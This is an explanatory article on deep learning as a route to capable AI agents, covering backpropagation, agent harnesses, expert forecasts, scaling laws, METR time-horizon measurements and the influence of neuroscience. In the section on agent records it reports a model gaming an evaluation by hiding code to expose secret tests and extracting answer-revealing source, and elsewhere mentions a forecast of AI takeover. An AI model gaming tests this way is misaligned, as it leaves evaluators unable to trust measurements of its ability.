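# Deep learning as a biologically inspired route to capable agents, and its spread across applications

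## What are deep learning, capable agents and biological inspiration?

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training them instead of writing out their instructions. The program is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple calculating units that are arranged in many layers and loosely imitate nerve cells. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the network makes few errors on a task or earns a high reward. Human intelligence comes from a network of nerve cells that learns, and some forecasters see this as a reason to expect that deep learning will produce the most capable AI agents. Agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions and responding to their results.

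Holden Karnofsky contrasts training with ordinary programming in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 blog series on Cold Takes. A programmer can tell a computer exactly how to find the database records that match a search term, and the computer will do it quickly and efficiently. Nobody can write such exact instructions for telling a dog from a cat in a photograph. Engineers therefore show a network a million labelled photographs and adjust its connections a little after each one.

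### Neurons, layers and backpropagation

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. For example, if the inputs are 1 and 2 and their weights are 0.6 and −0.1, the sum is (0.6 × 1) + (−0.1 × 2) = 0.4. A common nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output here is 0.4. If the second weight were −0.4, the sum would be −0.2 and the output would be zero. Many networks also add a constant to each sum.

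Without the nonlinearity there would be no point in stacking neurons, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side on the outputs of the previous layer. Their outputs form a vector, a list of numbers that represents the input in a form the next layer can use. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) explain in *Deep Learning for AI* that if the vectors for "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are close together, whatever the network has learned about one day carries over to the other. They also report that deep networks often generalise better than shallow ones with the same number of weights, so size alone cannot account for the benefit of depth. They believe depth helps because each layer combines the features of the previous one in many different ways to make more abstract features.

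Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation calculates these effects for all the weights in one backward pass from the output. *Deep learning* (2015), an earlier review by the same three researchers, describes backpropagation as indicating how a machine should change its internal parameters.

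The neuron above is enough to show the procedure. Let its output of 0.4 go to a single output neuron through a weight of 2, with no further nonlinearity, so that the network's answer is 0.8. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the slope of the error with respect to the answer is 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4. From there the calculation runs backward:

- Multiplying −0.4 by the 0.4 that came through the last connection gives the slope for that connection's weight, −0.16.
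- Multiplying −0.4 by the weight itself, 2, gives the slope for the first neuron's output, −0.8. The ReLU passes this on unchanged because its sum was positive.
- Multiplying −0.8 by the inputs 1 and 2 gives the slopes for the first neuron's weights, −0.8 and −1.6.

All three slopes are negative, so raising any of the weights reduces the error. With a step of one hundredth of each slope, the weights become 0.608, −0.084 and 2.0016. The network's answer rises to about 0.88 and the squared error falls to about 0.014. Training a large network means repeating this many times for billions of weights.

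Each multiplication or addition in such a calculation is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second.

### From a trained network to an agent

K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a convenient example of how developers build agents in 2026 because its makers published their training data, code and logs along with the finished weights. The largest model has 61 layers and about 379 billion parameters, most of them connection weights (K2 Team, 2026, *K2-Horizon*). It uses only about 24 billion of these parameters to process each token (a word or a piece of a word). Most of the layers contain 192 alternative blocks called experts, and the network sends each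 token through eight of these and one shared block. The model is a transformer, a kind of network in which each position in a text draws on other positions in proportion to how well they match it.

The first stage is pretraining, which means training on broad data before training for any particular task. K2-Horizon learns to predict the next token in web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in several languages. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge and uses most of the compute, roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by a common rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token. The K2 Team then continued next-token training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of agents at work, and extended the amount of text the model can handle at once to 512,000 tokens.

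In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network acts, receives a score for the outcome, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cold Takes illustrates this with AlphaZero, which began by playing random chess moves against itself and, after each game, strengthened the association between the positions it had encountered and the side that won. K2-Horizon's training environments include a sandbox (an isolated computer), a search engine and a simulated user, and a verifier scores each attempt. The K2 Team trained five separate versions of the model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. They merged the five sets of weights into one model and finished with training on demonstrations. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a similar sequence for an unrelated model,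 which was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens and later underwent reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments.

Training on prediction first makes sense because each example can provide more information than a reward does. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label chosen from N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits of information on average, and that a reward carries only a few bits. K2-Horizon's vocabulary has 250,624 tokens, so by this formula each correct next token can convey up to about 18 bits. A pass-or-fail verdict conveys at most one bit, and it may arrive only after hundreds of actions. Learning basic concepts, such as what a spreadsheet is, would therefore be very slow using reinforcement learning from scratch.

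Training still only produces a model that continues a text. To turn it into an agent, developers run it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line or web search. The model then outputs either a tool request or a final reply to the user, which ends the loop. If the output is a tool request, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. For example, if the user asks for a diagram in a project's README file, the model may first output a command to display the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt, so the model can use it in its next output.

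The prompt also serves as the agent's working memory. In Codex, each call to the model is independent, so the harness has to resend the conversation history every time. That history can outgrow the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. The model's weights do not change while the agent works.

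People write the harness and tools for this sort of agent, and deep learning supplies the part that chooses the next action. The forecasts are about this part. "Capable" refers to how many kinds of task an agent can finish, and how long and difficult they are. On the K2 Team's own tests, the largest K2-Horizon model came first or second among five comparable open models on most agentic and coding benchmarks, but it was clearly weaker at expert-level science.

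### The main alternatives

Engineers have other ways to make a machine act intelligently. Symbolic programs apply hand-written rules of inference to facts expressed in symbols. Decision-tree ensembles also learn from data, but they combine the answers of many small trees of yes-or-no questions, usually about the columns of a table. Search and optimisation solvers take an exact statement of a problem's constraints and goal and work through possible solutions systematically. Spiking or neuromorphic chips have units that exchange brief pulses, as nerve cells do, and can in principle either run trained networks or serve as an alternative to them. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain in enough detail to run it as software.

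Spiking chips and emulation stay closer to biology than K2-Horizon does, so an argument that machines should follow the brain is not enough to justify choosing deep learning in particular.

### Four meanings of "biologically inspired"

Biological inspiration can mean taking the brain as proof that a learning network can be intelligent. Human intelligence emerges from a network of relatively simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Bengio and colleagues say this observation originally motivated research on artificial networks. It leaves open whether gradient descent can find the right weights, and whether anyone can afford the computers and data needed to look for them.

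Biological inspiration can also refer to where engineers got their designs. Neuroscientists hypothesised units like the ReLU long before these units made deep networks easy to train. A part may work well or badly whether it was borrowed from biology or invented purely through mathematics, so its origin is a poor guide to its performance.

A trained network may come to resemble a brain in how it processes information even if nobody copied the brain, because both have to solve the same problem. In perception, for example, Bengio and colleagues see strong evidence that biological systems, like deep networks, build abstract features out of simpler ones. Testing for such a resemblance requires comparing the inner workings of networks and brains, because the history of the designs cannot show whether it exists.

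Finally, the brain can serve as a yardstick for the size of a network. Cold Takes summarises a forecasting method, "biological anchors", that equates the human brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with 100 trillion parameters to estimate the cost of training a network able to do the hardest things people do. By that count, the largest K2-Horizon model is about 0.4 per cent of the size of a brain. The method needs a defensible conversion rate between synapses and parameters, but does not require networks to work like brains in any detail. If the rate is badly off, the forecast will be wrong however good the rest of the reasoning is.

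### Three separate claims

Three claims here are easily confused. The first is that deep learning will produce the most capable agents, ahead of the alternatives above. The second is that facts about biology are a reason to expect this. The third is that deep learning will spread across applications in science, business and daily life. Test results for agents bear on the first claim, neuroscience on the second, and records of what people and firms use on the third.

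The forecast could be right even if the brain does not help us see it, because someone who knew nothing about nerve cells could still extrapolate from the performance of past networks. Even Bengio and colleagues, who place themselves in the brain-inspired tradition, call it "very surprising" that such a simple approach has worked so well with large amounts of data and computation, which suggests that the analogy had not convinced them beforehand that it would. And even if the brain is a good reason to bet on learning networks, the bet might still lose, for instance to whole brain emulation.

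The spread of deep learning does not depend on capable agents either. By 2012 Google had put a deep network for speech recognition into voice search on Android phones, and that network did not pursue goals over many steps. Deep learning could end up in every phone, camera and laboratory instrument while some other method produced the best agents. Capable agents might also leave much existing software in place. Where a programmer can write exact instructions, a conventional program is usually fast, reliable and cheap, so a firm whose payroll software already works has little reason to replace it with a neural network.

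## Why do some forecasters expect deep learning to produce the most capable agents?

Some forecasters base this expectation on what the brain's speed or layout implies for machines. Others hardly mention the brain, and reason from the history of AI research or from the resources that companies have already put into deep learning. Several of these arguments, even if sound, support only a weaker conclusion than the full forecast, such as that a suitable network exists.

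### Sutskever's argument from the speed of neurons

Nerve cells are slow compared with electronic circuits, yet people recognise what they see almost at once. Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google and soon to co-found OpenAI, drew a conclusion from this in an interview that Beyer (2015) published as *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. He called the argument an old one and recalled a paper about it from the early 1980s. With the figures he has used in talks, it runs like this:

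1. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
2. People recognise an object in about 0.1 seconds.
3. A neuron can fire at most 100 × 0.1 = 10 times in that period, so recognition takes no more than about ten steps in sequence, however many neurons work side by side at each step.
4. One layer of artificial neurons can do the work of one such step.
5. Therefore some network with about ten layers, if the layers are large enough, can recognise objects as well as people do.

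The figures are rough. A neuron that fires 300 times a second would allow thirty steps, and a signal may reach the next cell sooner than the interval between two firings suggests. Corrections of this size barely weaken the argument, because engineers can build a thirty-layer network as readily as a ten-layer one. Sutskever spoke of "10 or 15 layers", and said that the best vision networks of 2015 already carried out 25 steps or more. Statement 4 is a weaker point, because if a single nerve cell does the work of a small network, ten steps in the brain correspond to many more layers and far more artificial neurons.

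The argument also applies only to things people do in a fraction of a second. Somebody who spends an hour planning a journey has time for 3,600 × 100 = 360,000 steps in sequence, far more than any existing network performs in a single pass. An agent can take more steps by running its network repeatedly. Each token it produces becomes input for the next, so the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 61 layers, performs up to 366,000 layer steps in sequence to produce 6,000 tokens. Sutskever expected something like this. He attributed the success of deep networks to the number of steps they carry out one after another, and thought that models able to run for longer would do better still. But an agent can take enough steps and still produce a bad plan, and the speed of neurons is no evidence either way.

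The argument concludes that some setting of the weights would solve the problem, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent would find good weights or that anyone could collect enough examples. Sutskever called the existence of such weights the primary question and regarded the rest as a matter of getting data and training the network. His view held up in image recognition, where he and Alex Krizhevsky trained larger networks than anyone had before and got much better results. But in the same interview, he called the method's need for large amounts of data its "huge open problem".

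So the argument gives a good reason to think that deep networks can match quick human perception. But to predict which agents will be most capable, forecasters have to compare deep networks with other methods, and the argument gives no reason to think that those methods can't match it too.

### Legg's forecast of a learned cortex

In the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg (2009) predicted a complete agent with roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). He co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year. AGI usually means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though forecasters define it differently.

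Legg thought that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the remaining question was which algorithms to use. He considered the brain a sensible design for an AGI. One part builds models of the world in layers, from brief events up to long ones, and another does reinforcement learning. Neuroscientists told him they already had a good idea of how the reinforcement part works. It resembles temporal-difference learning, a method in which the learner corrects its estimate of future reward whenever a later estimate turns out higher or lower. The cortex, the brain's outer sheet, was much harder to understand, and Legg expected neuroscientists to be of little help with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine-learning researchers would manage without that help and, within ten years, build systems that learn hierarchical models powerful enough to fill the role of cortex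 in an AGI.

From this he derived a probability distribution in which the most likely year was 2025. The mean was later, at 2028, because of the weight he gave to the 2030s. He put 90 per cent of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

His outline of the design has held up well. Agents such as K2-Horizon are trained first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning, which is close to the division of labour he described. He was less accurate about the details. Today's agents do not use the techniques he listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, and the transformer did not exist until 2017. He also had in mind models of perception and movement, whereas current models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

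Legg used findings about the brain only as hints to narrow the range of designs worth trying. For example, people had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but he took its presence in the brain as evidence that it can be part of a working design. This inference is reasonable, but it does not show that a working design must include reinforcement learning.

Carl Shulman, a researcher, criticised the dates in a comment on the post. He objected that anyone giving a 90 per cent window of 18 years needs to explain why other experts, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagree. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and trends in computing had estimates similar to his, but admitted that his choice of people probably biased the comparison. In a 2011 interview, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which he saw a 10, 50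 and 90 per cent chance. The middle year matched his earlier forecast, but the last was much later than 2036.

At the end of 2011, Legg added a prediction that others could check sooner. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years: a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, separate networks had each of these abilities in some form, but nobody had combined them in one system. Legg was right about the direction of progress, but a network with most of these abilities arrived about three years later than he predicted. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, could caption images, hold conversations, play video games and move a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

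Legg has kept to 2028 ever since, but he has become more specific about what he expects by then. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now distinguishes minimal AGI, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people perform, from full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. His forecast has barely moved since 2009 if "roughly human level" meant minimal AGI, but it has slipped into the early 2030s if the phrase meant full AGI.

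In September 2026 Legg was still comfortable with a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and said it was premature to claim that anyone had achieved AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By his own judgement, the year he had considered most likely had therefore passed without AGI. Inc. Russia later reported that he had raised his estimate to 65 per cent after a series of mathematical and scientific results in November, some of which other researchers had not checked.

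### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI research that as computation gets cheaper, the methods that can make use of it eventually win by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they improve their programs by building in human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, while methods that can use any amount of extra computation keep improving. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods of this kind.

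He supports this with four cases. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with a larger role for learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer vision researchers replaced their hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with deep networks.

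Sutton considers the contents of minds too complicated for anyone to write down, and wants developers to build in only the methods a machine needs to discover them itself. The same reasoning is also a reason not to copy the details of the cortex, since a learning system with enough computation should find whatever is useful in them. Sutton and Legg both favor learning, but Legg treats facts about the brain as a guide to the right design, while Sutton mostly sees a risk that developers will be tempted to build them in.

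The essay also supports deep learning less than its popularity among deep-learning researchers might suggest. Deep Blue did not use a neural network, and its makers gave it a good deal of chess knowledge as well as speed. A future agent that relied mainly on search would fit the lesson just as well as one built on deep learning. Some of what people built in also proved useful. The convolutional networks that succeeded in vision are built on the assumption that a unit should look at a small patch of an image and that the same feature can appear anywhere in it. Sutskever traced the idea of small patches to what neuroscientists knew about the visual cortex.

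It is also unclear how far the four cases generalise. All of them have a clear measure of success, and researchers had either plenty of recorded examples or a perfect simulator. Someone training an agent to manage a factory for a year would have neither the examples nor the simulator. Sutton himself later criticised language models for learning from what people have written instead of from their own experience.

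### Prosaic AI and the scaling argument

*The Bitter Lesson* is about the long run, so the most successful method could be one that nobody has invented yet. In a 2016 essay, *Prosaic AI Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already raised the more specific possibility of "prosaic" AGI, which developers could build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. His sketch begins roughly where Sutskever's argument stops, with a large neural network that might reproduce the fast part of human thinking. Simple mechanisms for memory and attention might extend it to the slow part, and some form of reinforcement learning might train the whole system. Christiano presented this as plausible but not established, and he mainly wanted to persuade safety researchers to prepare for it.

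Measurements of scaling later gave people a reason to take the possibility more seriously. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained many language models of different sizes and looked at the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. When they chose the best model size for each amount of training compute C, the loss L followed a power law:

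L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11 per cent (a factor of 10^(−0.05), or 0.89), and a thousand times as much reduces it by about 29 per cent. These improvements are small for the compute they require, but they are predictable, and some of the trends in the study held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A company could therefore estimate how well a larger model would perform before paying to train it.

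The scaling argument adds two premises to this regularity: that lower loss brings greater ability at tasks people care about, and that developers can keep adding compute for long enough. If both hold, known methods may reach human level just by being scaled up. The first premise is the doubtful one. An 11 per cent reduction in loss does not correspond to any fixed gain in the ability to find a fault in a program or negotiate a contract. The formula cannot predict that gain, so people have to measure it by testing the models.

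Developers have also scaled up methods other than pretraining. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) revisits Todd's March 2025 article, which claimed that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute (letting a trained model calculate for longer on each problem) and agent scaffolding (the programs around the model, such as a harness) would all keep producing gains through 2028. By October 2026 all four had done so, and the abilities he had projected for the end of the year had turned out too modest. This supports prosaic AI if all four count as known methods, but the support is weaker if training models to reason at length counts as a new idea.

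There is also evidence that recent gains come from more than size. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, examined research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself. If so, better ideas about training are coming faster, and scaling explains only part of the progress.

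Outsiders cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

Some developers still list problems that larger versions of these systems may not fix. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away and has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029. Yet in April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved. Today's agents clearly lack continual learning, since their weights stay the same while they work. Developers may be able to compensate with longer prompts and better notes, in which case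 Christiano's conjecture would still stand. Or they may have to invent a new way of training. The new method would probably still adjust the weights of a large network, so AGI could come from deep learning without being prosaic.

Christiano now expects very fast progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that in November 2026 Christiano considered it possible that AI systems would take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until researchers have greatly improved alignment and security.

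### Money, chips and people

Deep learning could also produce the most capable agents because nobody puts comparable resources into any other method. Suppose a rival method needs only a hundredth of the computation to get the same result. If its supporters have a ten-thousandth of the computation that deep-learning companies use, they are still behind by a factor of a hundred.

Deep learning's head start includes its hardware. In 2009 Legg cited a paper in which graphics cards trained large networks around 100 times faster than ordinary processors. Krizhevsky's image network depended on his very fast code for such cards, at a time when few people could program them. Researchers in turn favoured networks that suited the hardware. Sutskever told Beyer that designers aim for efficient computation rather than biological realism. A method that does not suit these chips would need a new hardware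 industry as well as a good idea.

Deep-learning agents have begun to add to the advantage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026. The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of the team's staff.

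Existing investment in deep learning is a strong reason to expect it to reach a given level of capability first. It is a weaker reason to expect deep learning to remain the best method afterward, because it reflects what people have invested in rather than what the method can do. People will keep investing only as long as they keep getting results. Many researchers switched to deep learning once it began to outperform other methods, and they could switch again. Much of the hardware multiplies large tables of numbers, an operation other methods can use too, and coding agents can help write software for competing methods as readily as for deep learning.

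### What forecasters said when asked

On the forecasting website Metaculus, Barnett asked, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In about October 2024, the median forecast was 95.0 per cent and the mean was 84.8 per cent, from 267 forecasters. A month later, the mean was 85.1 per cent, and the median and the number of forecasters were unchanged.

A mean so far below the median suggests that a minority of forecasters were doubtful. If the upper half of the forecasts averaged between 95 and 100 per cent, the lower half must have averaged roughly 70 to 75 per cent. Both figures also predate the recent progress in agents. In November 2024 OpenAI was still preparing to launch its first general-purpose agent, so these forecasters had reached 95 per cent without seeing such agents at work.

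The phrase "based on deep learning" is a generous one. An agent that combined a neural network with a large hand-written planner might well qualify, and so might a network that learned by some procedure nobody has thought of yet. In November 2020 an online forum for people interested in AI safety asked its readers something stricter. It defined AGI as a unified system that matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, and offered three mutually exclusive routes to it:

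- deep learning with small variations, and no further insight of similar importance;
- one to three more insights on the level of deep learning;
- more than three breakthroughs of that size.

The organisers suggested, as an example of small variations, a future version of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, combined with reinforcement learning and scaling. Developers have since built something close to that. One participant was surprised by how many others thought AGI would take more insights of this magnitude. Another asked what would qualify, and proposed that a successor to backpropagation would count but an elegant way of learning from sight and sound together would not. Two people could therefore agree on every technical prediction and still choose different answers.

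All three routes are compatible with a "yes" on Metaculus, as long as the final system still relies on deep learning. The 95 per cent therefore does not measure how many people believed that known methods would be enough, and quoting it to support the scaling argument misuses it.

Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress lately. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Those predictions were about the pace of progress, so they show little about whether anyone can predict which method will produce the most capable agents.

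### The record of agents to late 2026

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how far agents have come. METR has people carry out a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that the model completes a task which takes a person time t is

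p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* table of January 2026 lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon grew sixty-fold in 29 months, doubling about every five months. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent, which hardly affects the trend. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

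METR cautioned about that last figure that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. When a model completes nearly every task in a set, the curve depends on the few it fails, so a single lucky or unlucky result can shift the horizon by many hours.

Cheating caused another problem in June, when METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's horizon was much shorter if attempts to exploit the test counted as failures than if they counted as successes, and neither choice gave a clean measure of ability. One attempt hid code in an intermediate submission to expose a task's secret tests, and another extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run with the same harness.

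METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks chosen for AI research. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about concepts. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also updated the time horizons. The new set of tasks includes much longer ones, for which METR estimated how long people would take, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities continued to grow exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

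One would expect this pattern from the way developers train agents. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and it is hard to apply when nobody will know for months whether a decision was right. Choosing a research direction is an example, and the most capable agents would have to do this sort of work.

Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the horizons mislead people about real work. He points out that a benchmark needs tasks whose success can be tested mechanically, and that these are tidier than the tasks people meet in their jobs. He prefers the figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours and 35 per cent of those of four to eight hours.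 By the formula above, with β set to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 73 per cent of six-hour tasks. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Naam also says that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The company's broader figures are less discouraging. In March 2026 its agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13 per cent of the longer ones. By October they did better on the longer tasks than they had on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate had at least doubled in seven months. A doubling every four months would have multiplied it by about 3.4, which these figures are too coarse to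 rule out.

Progress varied by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code to run finished models. Every agent in these records, from GPT-4 onward, relies on deep learning. The figures show how quickly such agents are improving and where they still fail, but they include no agents built in other ways for comparison.

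## How much does deep learning owe to the brain, and how closely does it resemble one?

Legg took the presence of reinforcement learning in the brain as evidence that it could be part of a working AGI. This kind of evidence deserves more weight if findings about the brain have led engineers to good designs before, or if the networks that work best process information much as brains do. Neuroscientists disagree about how much those findings have helped engineers. Their experiments comparing networks with brains gave encouraging results for years, but the results for the most accurate networks are much less encouraging.

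### The case that neuroscience drove AI

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, trace both deep learning and reinforcement learning to the study of brains and behaviour. By their account, artificial networks began in the 1940s as models of neurons that could compute logical functions, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt proposed how such networks might learn from feedback. They also credit neuroscience with inspiring later techniques, including dropout and experience replay. Dropout switches off a random subset of units for each training example, an idea motivated by the irregular firing of real neurons. In experience replay, a network stores records of what happened and learns from them again later. They trace this technique to theories about how two parts of the brain, the hippocampus and the cortex, share the work of memory.

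Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI. The 27 signatories, who include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, use this history to argue for public investment in "NeuroAI", research to identify ingredients of intelligence in the brain and build them into machines. Neuroscience may even have influenced the design of the ordinary computer. According to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design cited only one publication, the 1943 paper on neural networks by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts.

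How much deep learning owes to neuroscience depends largely on what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues include psychology and all other research on the behaviour brains produce. By that definition, an algorithm that grew out of experiments on animal learning owes something to neuroscience even if nobody involved had recorded from a neuron.

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, accepts that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain but thinks that ideas flowed mostly in the other direction. He argues that researchers can't discover computational principles in recordings of nerve cells unless they know what kind of pattern to look for, and that neuroscientists got many of their best ideas about this from outside biology, for instance from information theory and Fourier analysis. He agrees that inspiration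 is bound to be loose, since nobody would want to copy every detail of a brain, but points out that choosing which details to copy already requires a theory of what the computation is for.

### Two cases: convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning

Convolutional networks are probably the best-known example of a design taken from the brain. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single cells in a cat's visual cortex each respond to light in a particular region of the visual field, called the cell's receptive field. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on their findings in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained such a network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

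Both networks assume that all the units that detect a given feature can be copies of one another, shifted to different places in the image. Hubel and Wiesel's data from the cat contradict this assumption. The cells' receptive fields had different shapes, some with long narrow centres and others with large round ones, and ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also showed that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze.

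The false assumption that units are copies of one another made these networks practical. Suppose a layer has one unit for each of 10,000 positions in an image, and each unit takes input from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. If every unit has its own weights, training has to find 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 of them. Copies share a single set of 25 weights, so whatever the network learns about an edge in one corner of the image applies everywhere else.

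So engineers took the small patches and the layered arrangement from the cortex and added the sharing themselves. Gershman's case is incomplete, because Hassabis and colleagues name other operations that came from the same recordings, such as pooling, which merges the outputs of neighbouring units so that a feature's exact position matters less. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that decades passed between the discovery in cats and its use in modern machine learning, and suggest that the separation of the two fields might explain the delay. Another explanation is that engineers could make little use of Hubel and Wiesel's findings until they had a good training method and enough data and computing power to apply it.

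Gershman's other case is temporal-difference (TD) learning, the method that Legg's neuroscientists recognised in the brain. If V is the learner's estimate of future reward from a given situation, the error it corrects is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward received at this step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula explains a result from animal experiments called second-order conditioning. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food, so V(bell) = 1, and an experimenter then switches on a light before the bell without giving any food. With γ = 0.9 and V(light) = 0, the error when the bell rings is 0 + (0.9 × 1) − 0 = 0.9. The dog's estimate for the light goes up although the light has never come with food. A rule that learned only from food itself would leave it at zero.

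Hassabis and colleagues use this effect to argue that TD learning was inseparable from research on animals. Gershman questions this because of the timing. Sutton and Andrew Barto published major papers on animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments, but only the 1990 paper used TD learning. They had worked it out in between by clarifying the general problem of learning from reward. Gershman reasons that if the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981.

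This shows that the animal data were not enough to produce the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that Sutton and Barto did not need them, since an unexplained result can keep a researcher working on a problem for years. But the biology of the brain played very little part. The algorithm was already in use by 1997, when Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published their well-known account of dopamine cells, which seem to signal an error much like δ.

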